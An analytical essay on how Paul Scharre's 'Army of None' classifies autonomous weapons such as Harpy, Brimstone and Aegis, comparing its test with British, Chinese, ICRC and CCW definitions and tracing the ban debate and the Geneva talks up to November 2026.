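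Scharre used a Lockheed video of a simulated LRASM attack to find out who chooses the target. In the video, a satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches two missiles at a particular cruiser. The missiles lose contact with their operators and steer around unexpected threats. One then detects five objects, narrows them down to three that could be the cruiser, and attacks the one that matches. Scharre classes LRASM as semiautonomous because the sailor picked the ship and the missile only had to find it again. This is a reasonable reading of the video, but a promotional video shows just one way of using the missile, and not whether a crew could also set it to attack any enemy warship in an area.

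Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at vehicles and small boats, comes closest to being an autonomous weapon. Usually someone marks the target with a laser, but a software change allows another mode in which the missiles rely on their own radar. In this mode, a pilot fires several into a "kill box", where they find targets and divide them up by firing order. The manufacturer says that Brimstones destroyed three boats this way in a May 2013 test without damaging neutral vessels nearby.

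Scharre argues in chapter 7 that Brimstone is semiautonomous even in this mode. It cannot loiter, so a pilot who fired into a box with no targets would waste the missiles. He admits that the difference is small, because a missile with the same radar and software that could stay in the air longer would be an autonomous weapon.

Boulanin and Verbruggen interpret Brimstone differently. They write that it receives a target area instead of a specific target and in this respect works "very much like loitering weapons". They call it the only guided munition in service that can select targets itself. The two accounts mostly agree about what the missile does, but disagree about whether a pilot who knows there are enemy boats in the target area has chosen those boats or only the area.

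### Where the test is weak

Scharre's test is about how much freedom a weapon has to search, but freedom of this kind comes in degrees:

| Weapon | Time available | Reach | Scharre's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | A few seconds of searching | Several acres | Like a salvo of homing munitions |
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes of flight | 90 km | Semiautonomous |
| Brimstone, radar-only mode | Cannot loiter | More than 20 km | Semiautonomous |
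| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours of flight | 500 km | Fully autonomous |
| CAPTOR | Waits on the seabed | 7.3 km | More like an autonomous weapon |
| Ordinary mine | Possibly years | None | Special case |

Scharre gives no cutoff, in minutes or kilometers, between homing and loitering munitions. Boulanin and Verbruggen needed one for their data, so they counted only weapons that can loiter for more than 30 minutes. This excluded the American Switchblade, which is commonly called a loitering munition but can stay up for only 10 minutes.

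Range doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous either, since Brimstone can hit targets much farther away than CAPTOR could. The autonomous weapons are alike in that someone could sensibly use them without knowing of a particular target. Whether such use is sensible depends partly on cost. Firing a short-range missile into an area that may be empty is foolish if the missile costs a million dollars, but it might not be if the missile is cheap and the crew has hundreds. If a homing munition became cheaper, people could therefore start using it as an autonomous weapon without modifying it.

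Scharre classes TASM as fully autonomous and LRASM, which flies farther than Harpy, as semiautonomous. But by McGrath's account, a helicopter or aircraft would normally have found a ship before anyone fired a TASM, so its crew, like LRASM's, would have been attacking a ship that a person had picked. The important difference seems to be that LRASM can recognize the ship its crew chose, while TASM might attack another. This is hard to reconcile with Scharre's view that autonomy is about "freedom, not intelligence", because over a long distance a person's choice of target has little effect unless the missile can recognize that target well enough to attack it.

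Bob Work's interview in chapter 6 also suggests a sliding scale. He told Scharre that as weapons' processing power improved, commanders were willing to accept more error in a target's location, because the weapon could search the area itself. If that continues, crews will still choose "specific" targets, but the weapons will do more and more of the searching.

Scharre concedes part of this in chapter 21, where he considers how a treaty could separate fully autonomous weapons from advanced missiles. He writes that the disputes over LRASM and Brimstone show how hard this is without knowing both what a weapon can do and how its owners intend to use it. He thinks it would be easier to separate drones that return from munitions that do not. That distinction, however, would group Harpy with HARM.

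The test is still useful for weapons that aren't close to the boundary. A HARM crew and a Harpy crew know very different things at launch, which affects how well they can judge what else the weapon might hit. Scharre and Horowitz point out that if every munition with a seeker counted as an autonomous weapon, such weapons would have existed for nearly 75 years and there would be little new to discuss. This is a good reason to draw a line, though not necessarily where they draw it.

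### Autonomous weapons since the book

The book's count of one loitering munition was open to dispute even before it was published. In November 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted four Israeli loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets on their own: Harpy, its successors Harop and Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours.

The Harop has a data link that lets an operator choose its targets. Scharre says in an endnote that public documents do not make clear whether it can still attack radars by itself, and that the manufacturer would not discuss the details. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the Harop can attack by itself, but that users seem to reserve this mode for attacks on air defenses. Azerbaijan hit six Armenian targets with Harops in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers, and reportedly kept a human in the loop.

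The Mini Harpy, which followed in 2019, can fly for two hours and has a range of 100 kilometers. Kayser (2021) reports in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, that a person watching a video feed approves each strike, but that the manufacturer also offers a "fully autonomous" option. He thinks this most likely means attacking without approval. He warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others play it down, as happened with LRASM.

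Kayser found that many loitering munitions still reportedly needed an operator's approval but could search larger areas for longer and recognize more kinds of target. Parts were also getting cheaper, which made it easier to build weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. In chapter 3, Scharre expected the change to come from reusable drones, which can return home if they find nothing. He thought single-use munitions would remain too expensive to launch without knowing a target was there. Cheaper munitions would largely remove that obstacle.

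Battlefield evidence is harder to judge. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, from November 2024, mentions a United Nations report that a drone may have attacked militia fighters in Libya by itself in 2020, but notes that it is difficult to prove no human was in the loop. According to the article, drones in Ukraine could target people, but a human still directed them to do so. Under Scharre's test, a drone that steers itself to a target picked by an operator would be a homing munition, however advanced its software.

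The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in 2025, is a stronger candidate, although the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine may be well placed to examine the weapon, but it is at war with Russia. Even a close examination might show only that the V2U can choose its own targets, not how often Russian crews let it do so.

Scharre told Lipton in 2023 that the subject had been "kind of science fiction" ten years earlier and that the technology was now "very, very real". His count of one loitering munition is almost certainly out of date. His broader statement that fully autonomous weapons are "not in wide use" has held up better, because the known cases are still a few Israeli munitions, a Russian torpedo mine and some drones whose autonomy outsiders cannot confirm.

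## How reviewers and both sides of the ban debate used the account

Reviewers of *Army of None* gave readers different impressions of whether autonomous weapons were already in service. In his November 2018 review for *Arms Control Today*, Michael Klare wrote that some were, citing Harpy and Aegis in its Auto-Special mode. He mentioned that an Aegis crew can abort a strike, but not that weapons like Aegis are common and weapons like Harpy rare, so his readers would not learn which kind most countries have.

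In *War Machines*, a review for the website Lawfare, Carvin (2018) says the book covers systems with humans in, on or out of the loop, but names no autonomous weapon in service. Carvin writes that Russia, China and other countries are "believed to be developing" weapons that find, choose and attack targets without human intervention, and calls autonomous weapons very new. That is fair for weapons with software that learns, but Scharre dates the first fully autonomous weapon, TASM, to 1982.

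The Economist's *When weapons can think for themselves* uses "fully autonomous" for future weapons that can plan, solve problems and extrapolate from experience. It describes an anti-ship missile that selects its own targets as having only "narrow" autonomy. *Army of None* also discusses general AI, but its test for autonomy is "freedom, not intelligence", so even a simple missile can be fully autonomous.

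Sean Welsh, a machine ethics researcher who reviewed the book in May 2018, paid more attention to existing weapons and found the sections on Aegis and Patriot the most "eye-opening". (He mistakenly says that John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, advised the Navy on Aegis.) Drone Wars' *Book review*, which Peter Burt wrote for a British group critical of armed drones, opens with a story from Scharre's service in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six was reporting his team's position to the Taliban by radio. The laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but they never considered it. Burt asks what a machine would have done. Scharre's survey of missile defenses doesn't help much in answering that, because those systems mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft.

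The book's jacket also blurs the categories by stating that at least thirty nations have weapons that can "search for and destroy" enemy targets on their own. In the text, the figure of thirty refers to nations with supervised defenses, which do not search for targets. The jacket's phrase better describes Harpy, which Scharre says only a handful of countries have bought.

### Whether such weapons already exist

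Whether autonomous weapons are already in service depends on the definition. Bob Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that the United States had had one since 1945, referring to the Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that Navy aircraft dropped on Japanese ships. Under Scharre's test, the Bat was a homing munition because the aircrew chose the ship.

Britain took the opposite approach. Its military doctrine kept the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding that could grasp the intention behind an order. A machine that only followed rules, such as Phalanx, was "automated" no matter how freely it could fire. The government could therefore say that autonomous weapons did not exist and might never do so. Welsh notes that a House of Lords committee criticized the definition in 2018 for differing from other countries' definitions. China's definition that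 year was also narrow. It required, among other things, that nobody be able to stop the weapon and that the weapon learn and expand its own abilities. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up any weapon it had.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The ICRC includes some air defenses and loitering munitions, and regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

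The newest definition comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. It appears in paragraph 25 of a report that a group of government experts adopted by consensus on September 4, 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the paragraph, which describes a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its operator.

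The group's chair explained the wording shortly before the group adopted the report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. Scharre distinguishes semiautonomous from autonomous weapons in almost exactly this way, and the distinction would class Harpy as autonomous. The phrase and the example also resemble the Pentagon directive that he helped write, which is a likelier source than his book.

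The CCW text also departs from Scharre's account. The chair said that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. Scharre considers a Patriot battery semiautonomous when its crew must approve each shot. Read literally, the CCW text covers that battery in every mode, because it could fire by itself if the crew changed the setting. The text may also cover the AMRAAM, which a pilot can launch without a particular aircraft in mind.

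| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Missile that can attack only a ship its crew has chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Autonomous, supervised | Fully autonomous | Semiautonomous |
| British doctrine at the time of the book | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous | Usually not autonomous |
| CCW text of 2026, read literally | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

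The boundaries of a "system" are also uncertain. CCW GGE (2025), a draft from December 2025, required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. The legal scholar Aurel Sari objected in EJIL: Talk! that this could cover sensors and computers that merely might feed information to an autonomous weapon. Scharre also counts scattered parts as one system, but mainly to find the person who chose the target. That person may be hard to identify in a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several weapons may attack it.

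### Long use as an argument against a ban

Navies have had Phalanx and Aegis since the early 1980s. Both fire within limits people set in advance, under commanders who answer for the results. Opponents of a ban can argue from this record that autonomy does not make an attack unlawful. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. A commander can break those requirements with a rifle in a village, and can meet them with an autonomous weapon where there are usually few civilians, such as on the open sea.

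Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) develops this kind of argument. It points to the long history of such weapons and proposes principles for using them under a responsible chain of command. The paper is not independent of Scharre's account, since Work was one of the book's main interviewees and Scharre's think tank published the paper. A US paper for the CCW talks is better evidence that others reached similar conclusions independently, because it dates from March 2018, the month before the book came out. In it, the United States argued that automating the selection and attack of targets could reduce harm to civilians, and new technology could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defense.

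A ban on all weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves would also cover the ship defenses. States that depend on these defenses would probably refuse to join, or would define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban covered nothing they owned. British doctrine shows how easily a government can write such a definition.

The objection to a broad ban is strong, but the record of safe use doesn't fully support it. That record comes mostly from narrow defensive use, and even there both Aegis and Patriot have shot down aircraft by mistake. Success at sea shows that people can control some autonomous weapons in some conditions, but not that they could control one that hunts for vehicles or people in a city.

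### Existing weapons as an argument for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty can accept all of this and reply that negotiators should exempt the ship defenses. Arms treaties often contain such exceptions. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one meets a minimum weight, can detect and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. A country that relies on automatic defenses may still want a treaty. Norway has Aegis frigates, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the advocacy group Lex International naming Norway, Brazil and Ireland among the leaders of the push for negotiations.

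*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, also treated these defenses as a separate class. Published six years before Scharre's book, it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. It described Phalanx and similar systems as automatic, and as precursors of those weapons. But it warned that supervision could become so limited that a human on the loop was effectively out of the loop.

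The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turns the idea of exceptions into draft rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Another would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The paper argues that a warship remains a military target, while a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon finds it. Under these rules, Phalanx could still shoot down missiles and Harpy could still attack military radars, and a human would not have to approve each target.

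Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, argue for regulation in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), co-published by Drone Wars UK. They studied automation in air defenses and disasters involving these systems, including the Patriot fratricides and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. In their view, operators have real control only if they understand how the system works and what is happening around it, and have the time and ability to question its decisions. They conclude that decades of automation have left operators without enough understanding, time or ability in some situations, and that armed forces have come to accept this reduced role as normal. Bode and Watts cite Scharre's book and use much of the same evidence, so their study adds more interpretation than independent evidence.

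Bode and Watts thus see long use as a reason for concern, while Work sees it as a reason for confidence. A study focused on disasters can't show how often supervision fails, and the Defense Science Board's point about the huge number of safe encounters applies here too. But a low accident rate doesn't show that the supervisors were in control either, because the machine may just have been right most of the time. Researchers would need to know how often crews noticed a mistaken target and stopped the system in time to settle the matter, and armed forces publish little about that.

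The two arguments for a treaty also conflict. If supervision of air defenses is as weak as Bode and Watts believe, exempting these systems would leave a serious problem unaddressed. A treaty could instead let states keep them on conditions, for example about training and the time operators have to intervene. The campaign Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

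### Scharre's own position

In chapter 21, Scharre explains why the campaign for a ban was slow to define what it wanted to ban. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told him that offering a definition at the very start would be unwise, because it leads straight to a discussion of exceptions. Waiting makes sense for a campaign trying to gather support, but it lets governments support a ban while disagreeing about what it covers, as Britain and China would, given their definitions.

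The chapter discusses drawing a line between fixed and mobile weapons. Outsiders can see whether a weapon moves much more easily than they can inspect its software. But Aegis and Phalanx travel on ships, so a ban on mobile autonomous weapons would need an exception for them. One model is the Pentagon's directive, which treats the supervised defense of crewed bases and vehicles separately.

Scharre then sets out four options:

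- States could ban fully autonomous weapons. In his terms this would spare supervised defenses, but negotiators would have to separate loitering weapons from advanced missiles.
- They could ban autonomous weapons that target people. He thinks this more feasible, because armed forces have less need of machine speed against people than against missiles. People can also abandon a tank that a machine is hunting, but cannot escape being a target if the machine is hunting people.
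- They could agree on "rules of the road" for how autonomous weapons behave, to reduce the risk that machines start or widen a war by accident.
- They could adopt a general principle about the role of human judgment in war and work out its details later.

Scharre doubts that a complete ban would work. By Welsh's summary, he reads history as showing that bans succeed when a weapon seems horrible and has little military use, and when few countries need to cooperate. Autonomous weapons may seem horrible, but they are potentially very useful. Scharre also observes that supporters of a ban were "not major military powers", and suggests that most of them wanted to constrain stronger countries. Welsh answers that China declared its support for a kind of ban after the book went to press, and that nongovernmental groups led the successful campaign against land mines. The United States, Russia and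 China never joined the land mine treaty, so it is a good precedent for agreement without the great powers.

The Economist reports Scharre's point that countries would find it hard to check on each other because autonomy lies in software, not hardware. His survey of existing weapons shows that any rule that depends on use would be even harder to verify, because an inspector who saw an Aegis ship in port could not tell which mode its crew would choose in a war.

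Scharre's later recommendations are close to his second and fourth options. In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, he again considered a comprehensive ban unlikely and favored narrower steps, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC now wants the same ban, but its 2026 paper relies on its own legal analysis and does not cite Scharre.

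### The Geneva talks up to December 2026

The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 took three years of work under a Dutch chair. It characterizes autonomous weapons broadly, but a weapon is not illegal just because it fits the description. According to the ICRC, the draft that went into the final session would have prohibited using such weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also called for human judgment and control, and for realistic testing. Careful use of a ship's missile defense could satisfy rules like these, so the broad definition is less of a threat to existing systems than it may seem. The draft omitted the ban on targeting people, as well as an earlier provision that limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

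Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 130 states in favor of a binding agreement in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It found 76 willing to negotiate from the experts' text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but insisted that the work should not lead to a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

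The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva in November, had to decide what to do next. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

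*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so he is not neutral. By his account, supporters first proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about two on Saturday morning a new version left open whether the result would be binding at all. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text contained neither phrase, and on November 21 the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

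They have until 2028 to do so. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) carried a Swiss foreign ministry statement welcoming the mandate as a significant step forward and a news report in which campaigners called it disappointing. Both reactions are understandable, because states that had only discussed the subject since 2014 now have a mandate to draft rules, but Russia and the United States can each still veto the result. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as the supporters of the land mine ban did.

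Scharre's doubts about a ban have proved right so far, but his doubts about a shared vocabulary less so. Welsh reports that he thought states were still struggling to find a "common lexicon", and they have now agreed on at least a working description, though a provisional one. Türkiye said in September that it accepted paragraph 25 only as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, so states could still reopen whether a ship's missile defense is an autonomous weapon.
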